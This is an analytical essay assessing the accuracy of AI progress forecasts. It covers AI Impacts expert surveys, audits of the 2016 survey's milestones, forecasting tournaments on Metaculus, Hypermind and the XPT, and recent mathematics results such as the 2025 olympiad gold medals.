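Response rates have halved since 2016, which matters if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In 2023 Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The team found no sign that these differences changed the results much. But the people most likely to know about unreleased systems are under-represented, and this is probably getting worse. Portfolio reports that the survey team expects the 2024 sample to include too few researchers from the leading AI companies,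 because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which invitees are drawn.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys used the same 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. AI Impacts added seven in 2023, including wiring a house, building a website that takes payments and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Each respondent saw only a few tasks. As few as 24 people answered questions about a given task in 2016, compared with about 250 in 2023, so the early medians are noisy.

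### Two questions with nearly the same meaning

The 2016 panel gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 50% chance that they could do the same for every *occupation* by 2138. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first, but the panel put it 77 years later. The gap was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

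Grace and colleagues mention three possible reasons for this but don't claim to know which is right. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about real jobs may bring obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

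The answers about AI research suggest that many respondents did not base their dates on one consistent view of the future. In the 2016 survey, the median time until machines could fully take over the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 years among people educated in Europe to 124 years among those educated in North America. The forecast in the same survey for machines that can do every task, presumably including AI research, was only 45 years.

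Forecasts also differ greatly depending on whether respondents name a year or give a probability. In 2023, those who named years gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate and weights them equally.

The format of a survey question can determine whether a forecast turns out too early or too late. Alexander gives the example of a 2016 question about sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes. Respondents who named years put the 50% chance at 2020, and those who gave probabilities put it at 2026. Alexander dates the achievement to 2021, so the first forecast was about a year too early and the second about five years too late.

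Both 2023 audits of the 2016 survey used only the answers that named years. Levermore left out the other half of the panel because they had been asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and none of those dates had arrived. The ten-year date has now passed. Answers to such fixed-date questions tend to be more pessimistic, so scoring them would probably show that the 2016 panel's forecasts were later than the published audits suggest.

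### Grading the 2016 forecasts

Levermore's audit, described earlier, gave the 2016 panel a Brier score of 0.21 and found that AI had reached about as many milestones as the panel expected. Alexander more simply compared the median forecast dates with the arrival dates. He reported that the experts were too early on six milestones and too late on six, with "no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism".

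The six late forecasts in his table are for reconstructing a scene from video, transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering two kinds of open-ended question, and explaining a machine's moves in a game. Seven or eight forecasts were early, depending on whether half a year counts. He judged that phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and learning Atari games in 20 minutes were still unreached after their median dates. Sorting long lists and answering factual questions arrived a year after their medians, and classifying unfamiliar objects arrived half a year after.

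All six forecasts that proved too late were for milestones that the panel had placed ten years away, in 2026. The median date fell before 2023 for nine milestones, and by Alexander's dates only poker arrived on time. A well-centred panel would have had four or five arrive on time. The 2016 panel therefore seems to have been too optimistic about the milestones it thought were close. When checked in 2023, its forecasts for later years could only be shown to be too late, because a milestone that had not yet arrived could still arrive on time.

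Several of the verdicts are open to dispute:

- **StarCraft.** The milestone requires beating the best human players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. Levermore first counted it as reached. Alexander objected that DeepMind's program AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions, and Levermore changed his mind. Another reader replied that DeepMind had deliberately limited how fast AlphaStar could act, so an unrestricted version might well have won. That would arguably be enough, since the survey asked only about feasibility.
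- **The school essay.** A history essay had to get high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. Alexander thought ChatGPT could obviously do this. Levermore had looked for an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks, and found instead a history teacher who had given two of them 9 out of 20 or lower. He later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot met the standard, but it came out too late for his cut-off.
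- **Quicksort.** The system was supposed to write a sorting program "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that language models don't qualify, since their training data contain plenty of code for quicksort, a standard sorting method. Levermore took "given" to cover what the system receives when it is set the task, and not what it was trained on.

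Levermore published the panel's median dates, so readers can work out how much each dispute matters. He rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. The table changes one of his verdicts at a time and keeps the others.

| Disputed milestone | Chance credited to the panel | Panel's score if reached | Panel's score if not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 50% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Sorting very long lists | 50% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
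| School essay | 10% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Translating like an untrained bilingual | 10% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Simple Python programs | 10% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Transcribing speech | 10% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Explaining moves in a game | 10% | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The StarCraft argument doesn't affect the score, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Levermore's score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21 when he revised two verdicts in response to Alexander. The entire change came from the second revision, which counted the milestone of explaining game moves as reached.

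Any other disputed item changes the score by only 0.025, but the changes add up. If a strict grader rejects Python, transcription and explanation, the panel scores 0.14. If a generous grader accepts those three along with the essay and translation, it scores 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. The strict grader makes the experts look better, despite thinking AI achieved less, because Levermore credited them with only 10% on these items, partly by rounding down. The disputes also change the number of milestones reached by early 2023, from six if all seven items are rejected to 13 if all are accepted, against about nine expected. Levermore's own 90% range of 7 to 15 covers nearly all of this. The audits are good evidence against a very large error in the panel's general pace, but not much evidence for any more precise claim.

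### The 2022 round

The 2022 panel answered the same 32 questions, and Alexander graded it much more harshly. Nine milestones had already been reached, all before their median forecast dates. Eight of the nine were reached before the date by which the panel had given them a 10% chance. He also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which the experts expected milestones to be reached and the actual order.

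Alexander's table for the 2016 survey lists scene reconstruction as reached in 2021 and transcription as reached in 2022, but his table for the 2022 survey marks both as not reached. Counting them as reached would raise the total from nine to eleven.

Alexander graded the 2022 round in 2023, before any of its median dates had arrived. The earliest was 2024, for Angry Birds. No forecast could yet have proved too early, so we can learn very little from the fact that every visible error was a forecast that was too late.

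The eight milestones that arrived before their 10% dates are harder to dismiss. If a panel correctly gives each of 32 milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving by some date, we would expect about three at most to arrive by then. If the milestones are independent, the chance of eight or more is about 1%.

But three of these milestones (poker, classifying unfamiliar objects and simple Python programs) had already been reached when the panel answered, so they were not failures to predict the future. The judges attributed five of the others to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. Without the three old milestones, at least five of the remaining 29 arrived before their 10% dates, and the probability of five or more rises to about 16%. That figure is an upper bound, because a 10% date several years away implies a much smaller chance for the first few months.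 If that chance was 3% per milestone, the probability falls to about 0.2%. The five are not independent either, since they all depend on ChatGPT, so the panel's errors about the future were close to a single large error.

### Why did the 2022 panel miss?

If the panel didn't know what AI could already do, that could fully explain only its forecasts for milestones AI had already reached, and it doesn't explain even those very well. Newspapers had covered the poker program Pluribus, yet the panel put poker five years away and two less famous achievements, image classification and Python, only three. Three milestones are too few to settle whether this explanation is right.

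Respondents may also have been confused to find solved problems on the list. AI Impacts had deliberately kept the old tasks so that the rounds would be comparable, and a few respondents did answer zero. Alexander tests this explanation with the five ChatGPT milestones, which could not have caused the same confusion because nobody had publicly reached them when the survey ran. The panel still put them four to ten years away. Respondents therefore seem to have given estimates that long without being confused, although confusion may still have raised the answer for poker.

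ChatGPT is not a perfect control. Alexander says the right answer was "basically immediately", but he was writing after its release. A researcher outside OpenAI who said five years in July 2022 made a different mistake from one who said five years about something that had already happened in 2019.

Alexander favours the explanation that people, out of habit, place a milestone the same number of years away whenever they are asked about it. He takes the idea from "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. Someone who says "six years" to mean "hard but not impossible" will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the milestone is reached in 2023, the first forecast will look prescient and the second foolish, although the same habit produced both.

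The 2016 and 2022 surveys allow a rough test of whether respondents always predict that milestones are the same number of years away. If they did, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between the surveys, and if they had learned nothing new, the dates would not have changed. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between these two outcomes. The mean moved only about one year later because respondents predicted three tasks much earlier than before, by 29 years for proving publishable theorems, 24 for the Putnam mathematics competition and 14 for writing a bestseller.

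The median forecasts cluster at round numbers of years. In 2016, the medians for 15 of the 32 milestones were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six were exactly ten. Eight milestones went from ten years away to five, so their forecast dates moved by only one year, from 2026 to 2027. Respondents seem to have chosen from a few round numbers, and many seem to have moved to the next lower one over those six years. Their answers changed with progress, but only very coarsely, and choosing this way left no room for an answer of three months.

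Researchers' habit of placing milestones a fixed number of years away weakened in the 2023 survey, or was at least outweighed by OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 after the 2022 survey. Had the habit held, the forecast dates would have moved about a year later. Grace and colleagues found instead that they moved one year earlier on average, with 21 of the 32 tasks moving earlier and 11 later.

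Of the three explanations, the habit of answering in round numbers explains the most. It covers both kinds of arrival, and it fits with how little most respondents had thought about such questions. In 2023 only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would outperform people at everything. If this is right, the 2016 panel deserves less credit than its audits gave it. Its forecasts of "ten years" happened to fit the decade that followed, and there is no strong reason to think the respondents knew they would.

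### Regrading ten of the 2016 milestones

By late 2026, the median forecast dates for 28 of the 2016 survey's 32 milestones had passed, so censoring is now a small problem for that survey. The verdicts below are the author's own, and no panel of judges has checked them. The medians come from respondents who named years. A plus sign means the forecast was late.

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Verdict | Error in years |
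|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Reached in 2019 | 0 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | Reached in 2023 | 0 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | Reached in 2022 | −1 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 | Reached in 2022 | +4 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | 2026 | Reached in 2022, on weak evidence | +4 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | Reached in 2021, on Levermore's reading | +5 |
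| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2021 | Not shown by 2023 | −2 or worse |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | Not shown by 2023 | −3 or worse |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | Reached by 2026, by inference | about +25 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2066 | Not established | none yet |

Pluribus is the evidence for poker, and ChatGPT, which Alexander's judges accepted, is the evidence for factual questions. The verdict on essays follows both auditors, who eventually agreed about the capability and disagreed only on whether it existed by Levermore's cut-off in February 2023.

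The case that AI has met the transcription milestone rests on OpenAI's Whisper model, which came very close to professional transcribers in English. The milestone requires only the performance of "a typical human", but on audio with noise and varied accents, and one reader who tried Whisper on such a sample thought it did worse than a typical person. For the milestone on explaining game moves, Levermore relied on a Scrabble game in which ChatGPT gave reasons for its plays. Alexander had a similar experience at chess, until ChatGPT began making illegal moves. The wording of this milestone is lenient, since the explanation has to *feel* concise and complete to a layman and nobody has to show that it is true.

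The two game verdicts use evidence from 2023, so their errors are minimums and the true errors may be larger. The verdicts also show a weakness of "feasible" as a standard. Levermore suspected that nobody had beaten the Angry Birds champions mainly because no laboratory had seriously tried. If a well-funded team could have done it in a year, the milestone was reached long ago, but there is no record of it.

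In the Putnam competition, university students attempt problems with known but very difficult solutions. The best evidence here is indirect and comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the equivalent for school pupils. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six IMO problems in July 2025, within the contest's time limits. It scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, although former medallists graded it rather than the IMO. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score with official certification. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts DeepMind's score a year earlier at 28, enough for a silver medal.

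A gold medal is not the same as matching the best entrants, and both systems left one problem unsolved. But the milestone requires only that a leading laboratory could reach that level within a year, and by January 2026 language models were proving results that went beyond contest problems. The Putnam is therefore very likely within reach. If so, the 2016 median was about 25 years too late, while the 2022 panel's median of 2027 was off by about a year, despite the panel's failures elsewhere.

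The milestone for publishable theorems is harder to judge. It requires AI to come up with theorems good enough for today's leading mathematics journals and to prove them "routinely and autonomously". AI now contributes to research mathematics. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers whose authors made substantive use of AI, identifies 717 records of named open problems. The papers report as many as 521 of these as settled, while 93 are partly resolved and 103 remain open. One of the fully resolved problems was posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1943.

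This still falls short of the wording. People wrote those papers and chose the problems, so the AI neither worked autonomously nor generated its own theorems. Many of the problems are also minor. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the Erdős problems solved in January 2026 as generally regarded as low-hanging fruit, and some turned out to have been solved before. One was a question from a 2012 Chinese team-selection test for the IMO. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but kept away from AI systems. The models used in its preliminary tests solved none of them, though the organisers used those tests to help choose the problems.

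"Not established" is therefore a fair verdict, but that may soon change. If a grader accepts the milestone in 2026, the median forecast of 2066 will have been 40 years too late. The smoothed estimate in the 2016 paper, which combines both question formats, is 43.4 years, or about 2059, and will have been about 33 years too late. Some outsiders expected the milestone sooner. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes a 2020 prediction by the computer scientist Christian Szegedy, who noted that computers had passed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and extrapolated to theorem proving by 2030. His audience thought he was joking, because he had only two data points.

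The table covers the ten milestones with usable evidence, which are not a random sample, so averaging their errors would be misleading. The whole survey gives a fairer picture of the panel's timing. By Alexander's dates, eight of the 28 milestones with expired medians were reached on or before those medians, compared with about 14 expected from a well-centred panel. Another eleven had not been reached in 2023, but their median dates had not yet passed. They included writing a hit song, reading aloud like a voice actor, assembling any LEGO set and winning a 5-kilometre race with a two-legged robot. If about six of the eleven were reached by their median dates, the 2016 panel's near-term timing was about right. If fewer were, its forecasts for those tasks were too early, although its forecast for contest mathematics was decades too late.

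### The unsolved problem

One of the seven tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023 is to take a list of famous open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task within 27 years, or by about 2050. That was the most distant date for any of the 39 tasks, five years later than the date for proving publishable theorems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

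In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had settled a version of one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the problem has several versions. OpenAI's construction covers the versions in which an outside force drives the fluid, but not those without a force, which are what most people mean by the problem. OpenAI has said that it will not claim the prize.

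The claim had not been formally verified that month. On 11 September the Clay Institute, whose judgement counts most, gave it strong provisional support but did not issue a ruling. It stated that the problem "has apparently been settled", and that it would evaluate the claim and assign credit under its rules, in a process it called deliberately unhurried.

Even if the proof holds, a grader would have to decide whether it meets the survey's wording. The version with an outside force should probably qualify, because the question asks for any one long-standing unsolved problem and does not require winning a prize. The condition "without more input from humans" is harder to judge. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related constructions for about a year with Levent Alpöge and with AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. He says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their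 progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had typed into its coding agent, Codex. If human ideas did reach the system, the milestone's date is uncertain even if the proof is correct.

If a grader accepts the result, AI solved the problem less than three years after the respondents made their forecasts, and the median forecast was 24 years too late. Censoring applies here too, and this task drew attention because of the result, but the error would still be very large for a question that about 250 researchers answered. The panel also expected AI to routinely produce publishable theorems before it solved a famous open problem, and this result would reverse that order.

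## Tournaments of skilled forecasters from 2019 to 2022

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey could claim $50 whether or not their forecasts came true, and most had given the questions little thought. Forecasting tournaments instead pay for accuracy and attract people who forecast regularly. Three tournaments with AI questions opened between 2019 and 2022. They mostly asked for a number on a fixed date, such as the best score on a benchmark on 30 June 2022. The fixed date makes censoring much less of a problem.

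### Metaculus, 2019

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for the forecasters. The tournament had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked whether the forecasts were biased in one direction.

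A Metaculus forecast of a number is a probability curve, so Prieto could calculate how much of the probability lay below the true value. His test uses this share as the outcome's position in the forecast. If forecasters put 80% of their probability on benchmark scores below 85, and the best system scores 85, the outcome's position is 0.80. Where a lower number means better AI, he reversed the scale, so a high position always means that AI progressed faster than the forecasters expected.

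If the forecasts are well calibrated, these positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of the outcomes between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The positions shift towards 1 if the forecasts are too low and towards 0 if they are too high. Prieto compared the actual spread with an even one using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. He found no significant departure over all 69 questions. But with that many questions, the gap has to reach about 16 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so he could easily have missed a mild bias.

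Two opposite errors had partly cancelled out. The questions fell into four categories: benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of new papers in subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and publications. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. Prieto calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average position in each category. The interval for benchmarks did not overlap with those for computing power or publications, and it overlapped with the one for economic indicators by only two percentage points.

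Whether this crowd was late therefore depends on what counts as AI progress. Prieto raises the possibility that AI moved quickly on well-defined tests while attention and economic effects lagged, but doubts some of the evidence for it. One of the computing measures was the TOP500 list of supercomputers, most of which run numerical simulations rather than train AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference schedules than on growth in the field. If we discount the computing and publication categories, the main remaining result is that the benchmark forecasts were too low.

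The forecasts were also not very accurate. They averaged 0.70 on Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, against 2.17 for all the site's questions of this kind, and about 30% of them scored zero or less. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over the whole permitted range gets zero. The comparison is a bit rough, because an even spread is easier to beat when the question's author has allowed a very wide range. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual, or that forecasters may have put less effort into them despite the prizes.

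Some of the forecasts were also overconfident. When forecasters expected too much progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only one in five of the outcomes below the median would fall below the 10th percentile. Overconfidence is separate from a bias toward early or late forecasts, so an auditor who counts only the direction of the errors will miss it.

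### Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind, 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a smaller contest whose forecasts were much further off. In August 2021 his group asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions, to predict the best score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and recognition of images altered to fool the system.

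| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Within the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | no |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | no |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes |

If the four outcomes were independent, two or more would fall outside a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals only about 5% of the time. The two misses are not independent, because MATH and MMLU both measure language models, but the miss on MATH was very large. The forecasters had expected scores of about 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. On that path, AI would have reached 50.3% around the beginning of June 2025, nearly three years later than it did.

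The 2022 result was partly luck. The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model released on the day the question resolved. The previous record was 7% (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). If Google had released Minerva a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been judged too high, even though AI would have been just as good at mathematics.

That excuse doesn't apply to the later years. The forecasters' range for 2025 was about 40% to 60%. AI passed the top of that range two years early, scoring 69.6% in June 2023, and the record reached 94.8% before 2025 began, according to the resolution of Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

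Low pay and software limits evidently do not fully explain the forecasters' error. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be, so some intervals were narrower than forecasters wanted. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score for 2026 using software without that limit. Even with better pay and room for wider intervals, they gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026.

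AI experts might have done even worse in the first year, but the evidence is anecdotal. Steinhardt had been surprised by how much progress on MATH the crowd predicted for 2025. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, was also sceptical of that prediction. Other researchers sounded even more pessimistic in conversation, but had not registered forecasts that Steinhardt could check.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and they turned out well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4% from GPT-4, fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had another month of information, but the MMLU result fell far outside their distribution. Their median that July was 72.5%, and Steinhardt had already objected that combining the strengths of two existing models should give 74.2%.

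Steinhardt's method shows what an AI researcher can bring to such a question. He listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, estimated how many points each might add, and afterwards checked the list against what happened. By his rough reckoning, the 18-point gain broke down as follows:

- 8 points from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions
- 5 from a bigger model
- 4 from a better balance between the model's size and its training data
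- 2 from more training data
- minus 1 from less training on mathematics in particular

He had anticipated most of these but overlooked that developers would use more data and that a new model could be worse in some respects. He rates his reasoning "good but not great", which seems fair, though there were only two benchmarks to judge it by.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the contest as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. By 2023, however, Steinhardt himself thought the experts had done fairly well when they made formal forecasts with some money at stake, and better than generalists. He suspects that the effort helped and that experts who volunteer forecasts are more likely than others to be right.

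Even a forecast of a benchmark score can be hard to resolve. Within weeks of the June 2023 deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code. In the comments on Steinhardt's post, someone who had helped to collect the benchmark's human results argued that this score shouldn't count, because the contests ban calculators and a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every option. Another reader found nothing in the text of the Metaculus question that ruled it out. Counting it changes the result by nearly 15 points, which is more than the forecast error on MMLU in 2022.

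### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to questions about human extinction, because forecasters learn very slowly whether they were right and short-run questions that stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute attempted a better design with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast more accurately.

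The experts and superforecasters did not arrive at shared predictions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope had been that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine to produce good shared predictions.

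Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that 38 questions had resolved by the middle of that year. Four of them produced the clearest surprises about AI. QuALITY, in the third row, is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
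|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, the probabilities are presumably for a score at least as high as the one AI achieved, since any exact score would have almost no probability.

The domain experts gave each of these four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so the true ratio is probably closer to that for a single outcome, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The groups answering the AI questions were also sometimes very small. Only five domain experts forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030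 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They gave it a 9% chance, while the superforecasters gave it 1%.

A lack of warning does not fully explain the superforecasters' error on MATH. In the first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile forecast for 2024 was only 55%. Steinhardt thinks this was because they had failed to predict Minerva, or perhaps had run out of time to take it into account. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited the miss on Hypermind as a warning not to underestimate progress. They still gave the eventual result only a 9.3% chance.

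The experts' forecasts look less accurate on the cost of AI development. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, Hadshar compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. The median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts, while Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by between 6% and 11% a year and experts by between 6% and 20%, compared with Epoch's 34% to 91%. Some teams had argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that companies were cutting back. Epoch's figures are not final outcomes, but both groups' growth forecasts differ from them much more than from each other.

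### The same people on climate technology

Forecasters in the same tournament also overestimated progress in green technology, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives two examples. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million.

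These results suggest that the forecasters don't always underestimate technology. In both fields, the domain experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may well have known more about language models, but people may also tend to expect a lot from the field they work in. The four AI outcomes can't show which of these explains the experts' lead on AI.

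Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The educated members of the public scored on average 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about another standard deviation.

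Individual forecasters did not beat "no change" or trend extrapolation across the 38 questions, most of which were not about AI benchmarks. For AI benchmark scores, predicting no change would have been even less accurate than the superforecasters' forecasts. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to who will be right about AI.

### The olympiad gold of 2025

Both groups had given their lowest probability to AI achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome on which people had also made public bets. Shortly before the 2025 contest, held on 15 and 16 July, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had yet reached a gold-level score. Days later, OpenAI and Google announced gold-level scores for experimental models that had solved the same five problems.

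The date depended partly on the choice of problems, as Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five of the problems were rated 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000. Neither system solved the sixth, which was rated 50, a level only two other problems have reached since 2000. A year earlier, Google's specialised AlphaProof system had solved a problem rated 40, so the gold medals did not show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof on hard problems.

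According to Epoch AI, AI systems could already solve problems as difficult as the five that the experimental models solved in the contest. In May, Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved a US national olympiad problem rated 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, solved the olympiad problem rated 25 when given four attempts and earned substantial partial credit on two others. The main advance was in reliability, because the experimental models had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

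Someone could consistently give the result a 2.3% chance in October 2022 and find it unsurprising in July 2025. The forecasters misjudged the nearly three years in between. With a more typical set of problems, gold might have arrived a year later, so the superforecasters may have been a little unlucky with the date. But a single freak breakthrough doesn't explain their error, because ordinary models had come quite close to gold by then.

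### Why skill on geopolitical questions may not carry over

Researchers first identified superforecasters in a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Most of what we know about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical and economic questions with horizons of a few months to a few years. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) summarises an earlier study of such questions, in which specialists struggled to forecast their own subject better than specialists from other fields did. They also struggled to beat base-rate extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Starting from how often things usually change and adjusting cautiously works well on these questions, because most leaders are still in office a year later.

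This habit can produce poor forecasts on benchmarks. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, and it sometimes rises very fast soon after researchers start working on it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. In 2021 the record on MATH was 6.9%. A forecaster who started there and assumed steady improvement would have predicted something like 12.7%, whereas one who looked up how scores on other new benchmarks had changed would have kept a good deal of probability on much higher scores. On this view, superforecasters lack a suitable base rate more than they lack skill, and they could learn to use a better one.

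Relevant information is also less evenly available than in politics. Anyone can read the polls before an election, but very few people knew in early 2022 how well Minerva did on MATH. Some of those who know such results can't take part. One person who forecast in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT had learned GPT-4's MMLU result many months before the public did, so they skipped that question.

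Practice may also matter, since people who forecast elections and ceasefires regularly get results to learn from, while Steinhardt's forecasters had to wait a year for their first four results. Steinhardt attributes his advantage over the XPT's AI experts partly to practice at calibration. His median forecast for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as theirs (80.7% against 80%), but his 95th percentile was higher (97.5% against 95%). He thinks most beginners underestimate how wide a 95% interval needs to be.

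Still, the evidence that general forecasting skill fails on AI is not strong. The Metaculus crowd, which forecasts on all sorts of subjects, did best on MATH and MMLU in 2023. Its forecasts dated from after Minerva, so its task was easier than the one Hypermind's forecasters faced in 2021, but it also beat them on a question that both answered in the summer of 2022. The superforecasters' worst results all come from one period of unusually fast progress in language models. Their caution helped them on carbon capture, and it would have helped them on AI if progress had slowed.

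### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The XPT's organisers hoped to use short-run questions to judge between people who disagree about the long run. If the most accurate participants had been the most or least worried about AI, that would have been a reason to give their views more weight. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

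One possible reason is that the accuracy scores contain too much luck. A correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities is noisy:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability)

Reliability is the share of the differences in accuracy scores that reflects lasting skill. The tournament's reliability is unknown, but a quarter is plausible for 38 questions on which most participants did about equally well. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

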